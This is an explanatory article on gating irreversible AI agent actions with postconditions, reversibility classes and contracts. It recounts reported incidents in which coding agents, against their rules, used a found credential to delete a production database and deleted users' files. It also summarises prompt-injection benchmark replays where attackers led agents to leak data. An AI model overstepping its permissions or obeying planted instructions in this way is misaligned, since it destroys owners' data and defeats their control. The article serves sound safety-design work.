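# Requiring Checkable Postconditions Before AI Agents Take Irreversible Actions

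## What it means to demand a checkable result before an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs change files, databases, online services or the physical world. Agents now delete data, send messages, move money and change access rights, and some of these actions are irreversible. One proposal for making agents safer is to allow an irreversible action only if a program can check a stated condition on its result. Computer scientists call such a condition a postcondition, meaning a statement that must be true of the state after an action. The proposal draws on decades of work on program correctness, and its main difficulty is that the check has to happen before the result exists.

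### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the separate environment where developers try out changes. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The request named one operation, `volumeDelete`, and one volume (a virtual disk). By Crane's account, the database was gone nine seconds later, along with the backups that Railway kept on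 the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, firms had no record of the customers who turned up to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, and told ABC News that Railway's chief executive had restored everything within 30 minutes of hearing about the loss. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the recovery was possible because the company also keeps off-site disaster backups. The deletion had cascaded through Railway's records and made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. The two sides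 still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. The two sides agree on the request itself, and both accounts print the same command.

The loss was reversible, although Crane had no way to know that on Friday. Engineers classify actions by how fully they can be undone, and the correct classification here depended on a backup that neither the agent nor its owner knew about.

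Other losses followed in 2026. In September, a Claude Code agent told to modify only a test copy reportedly deleted about 48,000 original files in 103 seconds because a Windows directory junction (a folder entry that leads to a different folder) made the originals look like part of the copy. Cross (2026) cautions in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that nobody has independently verified this account. In November, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a current syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered only through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

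In each case, the owner had an acceptable result in mind that a short program could have tested: the production database still answers queries, the original files have the same contents as before, or nothing outside the old lecture notes has changed. These are all frame conditions, the part of a postcondition that lists what an action must leave unchanged. People rarely write them down because they seem too obvious.

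### Calls, effects and traces

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness, the program around the model, turns some of that text into action. When the model emits a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments, the harness passes the call to an external system, collects the result and adds it to the model's input. The model then produces more text, and the loop repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

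A call is distinct from its effects, which are the changes it causes outside the agent, whether or not anyone reports them. At PocketOS, the call was a single command. Its effects included a missing volume, backups that could no longer be seen, and rental desks without bookings. A reader couldn't predict these effects from the command without already knowing how Railway stores its backups.

A trace is the sequence of events that an observing program has seen so far. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, use the word more broadly, for everything on record that an agent run generates or consumes: instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, and the final response. They argue for examining all of this because even a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. They also found that few of the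 systems they surveyed report traces with protection against tampering. This weakens any safeguard that relies on the trace, since the safeguard can be no more accurate than the record it reads.

### Conditions before and after

The vocabulary for stating results goes back to Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Hoare wrote

P {Q} R

for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. For the PocketOS request, Q would be the deletion of volume v. R might be "v is gone, and the production database is intact". P would then have to include something like "no production service stores its data on v". The claim is conditional on Q finishing, so a program that runs forever satisfies it trivially. Hoare wanted proofs: from the text of Q alone, a mathematician could show that R follows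 for every starting state in which P holds, without running anything.

Bertrand Meyer turned this into an engineering practice called design by contract, which he set out in a 1992 article and built into his programming language Eiffel. The caller of a routine must establish the precondition, and the routine must then deliver the postcondition. Meyer added the invariant, a statement that must hold before and after every operation. A company like PocketOS could sensibly adopt the invariant "A restorable backup less than a day old exists outside the volume that it protects." The newest backup that Crane could find after the deletion was three months old, so as far as Crane could tell, the company had been breaking this rule for months before the agent deleted the volume.

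A contract is a precondition, a postcondition and any standing rules, written so that a program can check them. Eiffel can evaluate all of them while the software runs, and it raises an error when one fails. An Eiffel postcondition can also refer to values from before the routine ran, which lets a programmer state a frame condition, for example, that every file outside a given folder has the same contents as before.

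### Checking one run as it happens

A proof in Hoare's style covers every possible run of a program, but it requires a precise description of the program and of whatever the program acts on. Nobody has such a description for an agent, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters and on any text it receives, and the services it calls belong to other companies.

Runtime verification requires much less because it checks only the run under way. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether a property holds, fails or is still undecided. Its verdict doesn't apply to future runs, but it requires no theory of why the model produces its outputs. A gate is a monitor that can also stop, change or delay an action before it takes effect. At PocketOS, a flawless monitor without a gate would have accurately reported the loss nine seconds in, but could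 not have prevented it.

These properties come in two basic forms. A safety property is a rule that something never happens, such as "the agent never deletes a volume that a production service uses." Any violation shows up in some finite trace. A liveness property is a rule that something eventually happens, such as "every customer who is owed a refund eventually receives it." No finite trace can violate this rule, because the refund could still arrive later. Adding a 48-hour deadline makes it a safety property, because a monitor can detect that a refund has not arrived in time. Gates mainly enforce safety properties, and there are theorems about which properties they can enforce.

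Temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977, and it adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic:

- "Always" marks what must hold at every step. *Always, if the agent deletes v, then no production service uses v.*
- "Next" refers to the step that follows. *If the agent requests a deletion, the next event is a listing of the services that use the volume.*
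- "Until" ties one condition to the arrival of another. *No deletion until a person approves.*

In the last example, the standard definition of "until" also requires that the approval eventually come, which is a liveness claim. Somebody who only wants to block early deletions needs the weaker version, which still holds if the approval never arrives and the deletion never happens.

### The result does not exist yet

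An action changes the state from s to s′. The postcondition R is a statement about s′, but at the moment of decision a gate has access only to s.

This is only a nuisance when the action is easy to undo. The harness can run the action, test R on s′, and undo the action if the test fails. Eiffel works in roughly this order, running the routine and then raising an error if the postcondition fails. That is fine when the damage is a wrong number in the memory of a program that then halts. When the action is irreversible, testing afterward is mostly useless because the harness can't undo the damage.

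Testing R early, on s, does not help either. A second before the deletion, the PocketOS production database was up and its contents were intact, so a check of the frame condition would have passed without revealing anything about what the call was going to do.

There are three known ways to check a postcondition before an action takes effect. The first is to compute backwards from the postcondition to a condition on the present state, and check that condition. The second is to predict the resulting state s′, by simulation or with a learned model, and test R on the prediction. The third is to hold the effect back, on a copy or in a queue, until the check is complete. The first two depend heavily on knowing what the call does. According to Crane, Railway's documentation contained the sentence "wiping a volume deletes all backups"; a calculation or simulation that left out that fact would have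 been wrong about the backups.

Railway itself chose to delay permanent deletion. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), its notice of 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through its API now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through its dashboard already did. The delay gives a person or a program time to check the deletion, though it doesn't ensure that anyone does. In this case 48 hours would probably have been enough, since Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The delay works only because Railway controls when the data is permanently erased. The sender of an email usually has no such control once the message has left.

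### Why permission does not settle it

Both sides agree that the agent in the PocketOS story should never have had the right to delete a production volume. Crane asks for tokens limited to particular operations, environments and resources, and Abdelwahab wants tokens whose scopes match the task. Cross draws the same lesson from the later losses and recommends write access only to the files that a task requires. This is good advice, and a token that covered only the staging environment would have stopped this particular call.

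But a permission only links a credential to an operation, and whether a call is acceptable depends on more than that. Abdelwahab describes the request as authenticated, and Railway's interface executed it just as it would have executed one from an automated build pipeline. The same operation with the same token would have been routine cleanup on a test volume that nobody used any more. If a company employs an agent to clear out unused volumes, that agent must have the right to delete volumes. Whether a deletion is acceptable or disastrous then depends on whether a live service still needs the volume, which is a fact about the state of the system. A permission narrow enough to capture that fact is a precondition.

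Confirmation steps have a similar gap. Crane proposes that anyone deleting a volume should have to type its name, in a way that an agent cannot complete by itself. This checks that someone means to delete that volume, but an engineer who wrongly thinks the volume belongs to staging will still type the name correctly.

Written instructions are weaker still. By Crane's account, the agent's rules already forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. He concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", which supports the case for putting safety requirements in the running system as well as in the model's training. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. That explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model will generate a plausible account of almost anything on request. But it does identify an assumption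 the agent had not verified, that the deletion would affect only staging. A gate could have checked that assumption against the hosting company's records before letting the call through.

But someone would have had to think of that check beforehand, which is hard in open-ended settings, where nobody has listed the tasks, tools and consequences in advance. A build pipeline is close to the opposite. It sends much the same calls every night, so an engineer can write a condition for each. The PocketOS agent was working on a staging task that did not involve deleting a volume, but from its command line it could send a request to any service whose credentials it found.

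Restricting agents to a fixed set of predefined tools helps with some of this, and Railway now offers a server that does so. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue seems too strong, because the restriction only covers what an agent does through that server. The April agent bypassed Railway's protected routes and reached the data through an older one. An agent can also do harm with a predefined tool by applying it to the wrong object.

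The consequences are harder to list than the tools. Before the full recovery, PocketOS ran on its three-month-old backup, and its newest customers had no accounts in the restored database. Stripe, the payment service, still had their records and kept billing them. An engineer writing a postcondition for deleting a disk would have had little reason to mention Stripe.

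## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Writing a postcondition takes effort, and most of an agent's calls don't need one. If an agent reads forty files and then sends one email, only the email needs a check. A gate therefore has to sort calls before they run. If it treats a destructive call as harmless, the call runs unchecked, but if it treats too many calls as dangerous, people stop reading the approval prompts. Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, a design for the software that runs agents, that overloaded operators approve everything, so a gate that stops on every irreversible call protects very little.

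### Five classes

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose sorting calls into five classes by what it would take to recover from them. They also built a program that assigns a class to each proposed call. The examples in the table come from their registry of draft labels for real tools. Git is the system most programmers use to track versions of their files, and SQLite is a small database.

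| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act | Show the changes waiting for the next Git commit |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact prior state | Act, then notify | Make a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance | Create a SQLite table |
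| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Withdraw changes from the next Git commit |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Never without explicit authorisation | Run a SQLite query that writes data |

R3 also includes all changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical state. The classes describe only calls that succeed as requested, so they don't cover tool malfunctions. They also don't account for severity. A mistaken payment that the bank refunds a week later may count as compensable, even if the company missed its payroll in the meantime.

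The line between R1 and the classes above it matters most, since an agent may cross it only with approval. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

- A full record of the prior state exists, in a version history or in a copy that someone made before the call.
- The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else stepping in.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

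An audit log may meet the requirement for a record without giving the actor a way to restore anything. The PocketOS deletion was R3 at best, because only Railway could restore the data. Crane didn't know the data could be restored and would reasonably have called the deletion R4. Even restoring the database could not undo the trouble at the rental desks.

### Disclosure has no undo

People can't be made to forget what they have read, so Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. An operator can lower the class of many other calls by documenting a reason, but can't do so for a call that still discloses content to outsiders.

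It is not always clear when this rule applies, because many services send notifications as a side effect, for instance when somebody edits a shared page. The scheme excludes incidental notifications and classifies the edit by whether the page itself can be recovered. A reviewer who counts every notification as a disclosure will assign a higher class, and the two researchers concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

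Other schemes classify messages more leniently. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) lists a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise lists a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation as compensable, though the system's rollback dialog marks the effects it cannot undo automatically. Metere, by contrast, counts sending an email as irreversible.

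The disagreement is mostly about what needs repairing. If the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, a correction repairs nearly everything, but if it had a salary list attached, a correction repairs nothing. Both emails use the same tool, so a gate that checks only the tool's name can't tell them apart. R4 therefore seems the safer default for messages to outsiders, but it means prompting a person about many routine emails, such as those giving meeting times.

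### The same tool in different classes

A database tool may count rows or delete a table, depending on the query it receives. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool a base class that matches its broadest possible effect. An ordered list of rules can then lower the class for particular arguments, and the first matching rule applies. A call with missing or unexpected arguments usually keeps the base class. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class.

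They advise writing each lowering rule to match a narrow form that is known to be safe. Checking only that dangerous keywords are absent is much weaker, because even a query that begins with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading, may call a function that changes data.

Whether an action can be undone depends as much on the deployment as on the call's arguments. Overwriting a file is restorable if the harness saves a copy first, but may be irreversible if it doesn't. An operator who wants to claim R1 on this basis has to declare what the harness saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. The harness must confirm the copy before the call runs, or the call goes back to its original class. The classifier only checks that a confirmation exists. It doesn't make the copy and can't verify that the copy is complete.

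Metere takes this idea further and defines reversibility by the route a call takes. A write is reversible if the runtime sends it through its own buffer, where it can commit or discard the change, and irreversible if it takes any other route, so the runtime doesn't have to analyse the filesystem. Before May, Railway's 48-hour recovery window also depended on the route, covering deletions made through the dashboard but not those made through the API.

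An action's rating can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a session guard that records whether the agent has read any data. Once it has, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list.

Tools that nobody has classified get R4. This is the only sensible default, since there is no evidence that an unlisted tool's actions can be undone. But it has a large effect in open-ended settings, where an agent may meet new tools every day and the gate refers every use of an unclassified tool to a person.

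One partial remedy is to use the hints that tools already carry. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool's publisher mark it as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning it interacts with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi map read-only tools to R0 and other open-world tools to R4. Of the remaining tools, they map destructive ones to R3 and the rest to R1. No combination of hints yields R2, because the protocol cannot express compensation. A publisher can write anything in these hints, so the MCP specification warns against relying on them unless their source is trusted.

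### How good are the labels?

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It labels 333 of them R0, 115 R4, and the other 88 one of the three classes in between. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore R4. All the labels are drafts that the researchers wrote and audited with AI assistance.

They compared the drafts with the publishers' hints for the 481 tools where they could verify both. The class differed for 118 tools, with the hints giving the stricter class for 85 and the looser one for 33. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the gate prompts a person. It would prompt for 41 of these only under the hints and for 20 only under the registry. Ten tools that the registry labels irreversible have a read-only hint. Neither set of labels is ground truth, so this comparison can't show which is right.

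Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. This is weak evidence for or against the draft labels' accuracy, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches from AI proposals. At least one proposal was wrong because it overlooked an option that lets a browser search tool write its output to a file.

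Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. The review confirmed 58 of 68 labels in the two end classes, R0 and R4, but only 17 of 80 in the three classes between them. Of the 31 tools that the registry calls restorable (R1), only one kept that label, and the other 30 moved to higher classes. This matters because R1 lets an agent change things without asking. The overall match rate of 51% exaggerates the disagreement across all tools, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry.

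The software also passed all 738 checks of its argument rules. The expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are right.

### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested the gate on 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. All the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

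The attacker achieved their goal in 47 of the 949 runs that contained an injection. In 29 of those, the researchers could tie the success to a particular action. They then counted how many of these 29 actions each policy would have stopped for approval, and how often it would have required approval during the 1,209 benign runs.

| Policy | Harmful actions stopped | Prompts in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
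| Stop only high-severity calls | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Stop every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web reading treated as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The guard caught eleven more harmful actions with nine more prompts, and in all eleven cases it had treated fetching a web page as a possible leak. That is a reasonable worry, because a web request goes to an outside server, and an attacker can have the agent put private data into the address. But when the researchers treated web reading as ordinary reading, the gain disappeared, as the last row shows. All eleven cases also come from one of the benchmark's settings, a simulated Slack workspace. A simple rule that stopped every write and every web fetch would probably have caught the same eleven, so the replay gives little support to the five-way classification itself.

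The replay also suggests that reviewing the guard's prompts would be a lot of work. Of the 770 benign runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the guard without a prompt. Saving copies of files first, so that edits could count as R1, removed only one of the 1,904 prompts. These figures are projections from old recordings, so they don't show whether a person would have refused the harmful calls or what the agent would have done next.

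### When the undo does damage

The recovery experiments are the strongest part of the study, because here the researchers actually ran the undo and looked at what came back.

The first action tested was an agent's edit to a text file. Restoring the copy saved before the edit worked every time, as long as nobody had changed the file since. When a colleague had edited a different paragraph in the meantime, restoring the copy erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

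The registry labels Git commits R1 because Git has a documented way to undo them, the soft reset. The reset worked for ordinary commits. When a commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the files and the branch position but lost the markers that record a merge in progress, so committing again would create an ordinary commit with no link to the second branch. The result was worse when a contributor had committed after the agent. Because the command goes back one commit, it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

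The SQLite tests are the most relevant to postconditions. An agent creates a table, someone else adds a row to it, and the undo drops the table. A postcondition that only checks whether the database matches its state before the agent acted would pass, even though the other person's row is gone. The check therefore also needs a frame condition that protects changes other people made in between. In the experiments, a guard of this kind prevented the undo from dropping the table, which kept the row.

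Whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor (one with formatting buttons) was lost in all three. The registry labels closing a tab R3, but no single label could be right for all of these cases.

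These tests were all small and deliberately chosen, with two to four variants each and no simultaneous writers, so they don't measure how often undo fails in general. But they show that having an undo command is weak evidence that an action is restorable.

### Searching for an inverse

A registry works only if someone has already classified the tool. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine reversibility when the call is made, by searching for a sequence of actions that would undo the action. If the gate can't find one, it blocks the call.

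The search still relies on hand-written knowledge. For each tool that changes something, a curator records which other tool reverses it and how. The search combines these records with the current state of the database and gives each undo step *u* a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the curator's confidence in the record.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
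- A compensating action scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or that has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

The gate blocks any call that scores below 0.80. The compensations that passed in the experiments scored 0.855 or 0.81, close enough to the threshold that whether they passed depended a good deal on how the curator weighed a cancellation fee.

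Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six fairly small models on the three τ²-bench settings, and average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The clearest gains were in the airline setting, where Qwen3-8B went from 0.351 to 0.462. In the retail setting, the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 after the gate blocked 150 of its attempts to process a return of delivered goods. Returns are hard to reverse, but an agent shouldn't refuse them for that reason, because a return is often what the customer wants.

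Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. One variant kept only the records of exact inverses. The airline has none, so the gate refused practically every change. This worked about as well as reasoning about inverses, raising reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. POLAR also never ran the undo sequences it found, and the Git results give some reason to doubt an undo that has never been run.

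Zhai and colleagues approach the matter from a different problem, that of a user who changes a request while the agent is halfway through it. They sort actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to a state that is acceptable under the new request.
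- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

They conclude that once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, a better planner can't help and only different tools could. They measure a task's flexibility by its reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The ratio ignores how often the agent uses each tool, so an agent with nine harmless tools and one that sends payments scores 0.9 even if it only sends payments. Their experiments used simulated tools, with every action already labeled with its correct class.

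Their formal definition of the idempotent class also has a flaw that would matter to a gate. They describe these actions as not changing the world, but the formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that requirement, so a gate built on the formula would put deletion in the same class as reading.

### Earlier definitions from reinforcement learning

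In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers in this field needed a definition of reversibility well before language models had tools, because a robot that breaks itself while exploring can't learn anything more.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. It calls an exploring policy, or rule for choosing actions, δ-safe if a single return policy would bring the agent back to its home state with probability at least δ whenever someone recalls it. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but the paper also gives a stricter condition that is easy to compute.

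Two of their counterexamples apply directly to agents with tools. In one, a safe policy and an unsafe policy both take the same action in the same state, so the action alone is neither safe nor unsafe. Any scheme that labels single calls has this problem, and the session guard only partly solves it. In the other, which they count as unsafe, one of two routes certainly leads back, but the agent doesn't know which. PocketOS was in a similar position on the Friday of the deletion.

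*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy to do the task and another to reset the environment. The reset policy blocks a task action and takes over if the estimated value of resetting afterward is too low. In the simplest version, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed. In a small grid world, raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%. However, the reset policy learns from experience, so it can still miss a dangerous state early in training.

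Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that "can the agent get back?" is too crude a question. The answer is no whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. R4 has the same weakness, since it covers a query that changes one row and a query that changes all of them. An outright ban on irreversible actions would also forbid making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Their alternative measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off:

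d(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, and *s*′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. R(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can reach state *x* from *s*, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states. The agent's penalty is proportional to d, and a large enough reward can outweigh it, so the agent can still make the omelette.

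The choice of baseline mattered a lot. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent also had an incentive to prevent irreversible changes by other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt before the customer could eat it. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step removed this incentive. But the exact measure requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues could do only in grid worlds.

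Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, looked for a less demanding method. They define the reversibility of action *a* in state *s* as the highest probability, over all policies, of getting back to *s* after taking *a*. To estimate it, they train a classifier on pairs of observations to predict which came first. If a vase is always whole first and broken later, breaking it is probably irreversible. One version of their agent rejects any action whose estimated reversibility falls below a threshold.

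*Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that this shortcut looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, which hides longer ways back, and that it applies one threshold to very different situations. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, add that it fails on objects that have stopped moving. An object on the floor beyond a robot's reach looks the same from one moment to the next, so the order of events doesn't show that it is lost for good. To get reliable labels, they save the complete state of a physics simulator, search for a way back and then restore the saved state. This requires an environment they can copy, which an agent working on other companies' live services doesn't have.

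## Writing the condition as a contract

When a gate has classed a call as irreversible, it needs a condition to check. Engineers usually write one in a later version of Hoare's notation:

{P} a {Q}

Here P is still the precondition, a is the action, and Q is the postcondition, which Hoare called R. In an ordinary program, P and Q describe variables in memory. For an agent, they have to describe files, accounts and services, which a program can check only by querying them.

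### A contract for deleting a volume

Suppose an agent must delete storage volumes that developers no longer need for testing. In the contract below, V and V′ are the sets of volumes in the account before and after the call. For a volume u, h(u) and h′(u) are its hashes before and after the call, where a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the volume's contents change.

| Clause of {P} delete(v) {Q} | Exact condition | How a program checks it |
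|---|---|---|
| P1: v is a test volume | v ∈ V, and no production service uses v | Request the list of volumes and the services attached to them |
| P2: a tested backup exists elsewhere | Some backup b is stored outside v, and restoring b gives a volume with hash h(v) | Restore b on a spare machine and compare hashes |
| Q1: v is gone | v ∉ V′ | Request the list again |
| Q2: every other volume is unchanged | For every u in V except v, u ∈ V′ and h′(u) = h(u) | Compare with the list and hashes saved before the call |

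The PocketOS deletion would have failed P1, because a production service used the volume. It would also have failed P2, because PocketOS had no current backup stored elsewhere, let alone a tested one.

Many simpler checks test only whether an object exists. *StateMirror* (2026), a system for coding agents, flags a tool call as hallucinated if the call relies on something that is false in the current workspace. That kind of check would catch a request to delete a nonexistent volume, but the PocketOS volume did exist.

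Q1 on its own is just as weak. It holds whether the call deletes only v or every volume in the account. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) calls this a partial postcondition and gives the example of a sorting program. If the postcondition requires only that the output be as long as the input, it accepts a program that sorts the list in the wrong order. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns that an incomplete check may pass a call that only partly succeeded.

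### The frame problem

Q2 is the frame condition, and it is much harder to get right than the other clauses. As written, it is too strict, because a production database changes whenever a customer books a car, so its hash will probably differ after any deletion, even a harmless one. An engineer could instead require that every other volume still exists and that the databases still answer queries. But a call that also removed a few rows from another database would still satisfy that version.

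Q2 is also too loose, because it covers only volumes. P2 requires a backup before the call, but nothing in Q requires the backup to exist afterward. If the host keeps b in a separate backup system and deletes it along with v, the call satisfies the whole contract but leaves the company with no copy. Adding "b still exists" closes this gap. Access rights, scheduled jobs and the customer records at Stripe would each still need their own clause.

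John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 while trying to express in logic how actions change the world. To prove that one person could reach another by telephone, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They noted that n actions and m facts that might change might require m × n such statements, and they called this the frame problem. By that count, a hosting account with 50 operations and 1,000 resources would need 50,000 statements, and the list would still omit any fact that nobody had thought of.

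In STRIPS, a planning program from the early 1970s, the description of each action lists only the facts that the action makes true or false, and the planner assumes that everything else stays the same. *Contract2Tool* (2026) traces today's tool contracts to STRIPS and tries to learn each tool's preconditions and effects from observable evidence, since most earlier work assumes that somebody has supplied them. The STRIPS assumption is safe inside a planner, where facts change only according to the planner's own rules, but an action on a live service can have effects that its description omits.

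Another partial answer is to limit which resources a call may touch. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each tool declares three things:

- its type of effect, which is pure computation, reading, correctable writing or destruction
- whether calling it twice leaves the same state as calling it once
- its footprint, a pattern that describes the resources it touches

A program can then check recorded calls against the declarations without a judge model or human labels. In one test set, it counted 94 deletions and sends that the untrained base model made without confirmation. Footprints also shorten the frame condition to one line stating that nothing outside the footprint has changed.

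That line is only as reliable as the declaration unless something enforces it. If the harness runs a call in a sandbox that can write to only one folder, the operating system blocks writes anywhere else, whatever the tool's publisher declared. The sandbox has to check the files' real location, though, or a directory junction like the one in September's file loss could lead outside the folder. And a sandbox on the agent's machine can't control what a hosting company does once it receives a request.

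Complete frame conditions are practical in small, closed worlds. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a handwritten checker for each of 69 software operations tasks. Each checker lists the objects the agent should change and everything that must stay untouched, and compares the environment before and after the run. This works because every task runs in an isolated container whose contents the researchers chose. Relative reachability, the measure from Krakovna and colleagues, needs no such list, but it needs a model of all the states the agent could reach.

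### Checking the returned result

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give each tool t a contract {Pₜ} t {Qₜ}. Their system keeps a trusted state S, a table of names, values and types that records what the agent has established so far, such as "location: New York". Pₜ is a test on S. Qₜ is a test on S together with r, the result that the tool returns. The system works through these steps:

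1. It finds tools that suit the request and skips any whose precondition fails on S.
2. It runs the best remaining tool.
3. It tests Qₜ on the returned result.
4. If the test passes, it adds the result to S. If not, it discards the result, leaves S as it was and tries another tool.

In one example, a weather service returns a temperature and the word "sunny", but no humidity. The postcondition requires humidity, so the system drops the result and queries a second service.

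This is harmless for weather, but it could be expensive for payments. Suppose a payment tool moves the money and returns a receipt with one field missing. Qₜ fails, S contains no payment, and the system tries another payment tool. If that one succeeds, the customer has paid twice, but the agent's record contains only one payment. ToolGate's postcondition keeps bad data out of the agent's record, but it doesn't prevent the tool from doing harm.

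Contracts helped agents complete tasks when Liu and colleagues tested them on parts of MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to real tool servers. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate was 57.0%, compared with 51.5% for the best competing method. The rate fell to 52.5% without the precondition checks, to 46.2% without the postcondition checks and to 37.6% without either.

The contracts rejected 29.4% of all tool calls on this benchmark. Preconditions stopped 17.6% before they ran, most often because the model had invented a value such as a file ID. Postconditions rejected the other 11.8%, but only after the tool had run. Over half of those were empty results, which are useful to catch because services often return them with a success code.

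This kind of condition could test whether the hosting company reports that v is gone, but it could test Q2 only if the tool also returned the state of every other volume.

### Rules for a whole session

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, writes a contract for the agent's whole session instead of for one tool:

C = (P, I, G, R)

P contains preconditions, which must hold at the start of the session. I contains invariants, which must hold in every state, and G contains "governance" rules, such as spending limits, which every action must obey. R is a recovery mechanism that maps a broken rule to corrective actions. The contract has no postconditions for individual actions, so it can't specify what a particular deletion should achieve, though an invariant such as "a restorable backup exists outside the volume" can partly serve as a frame condition.

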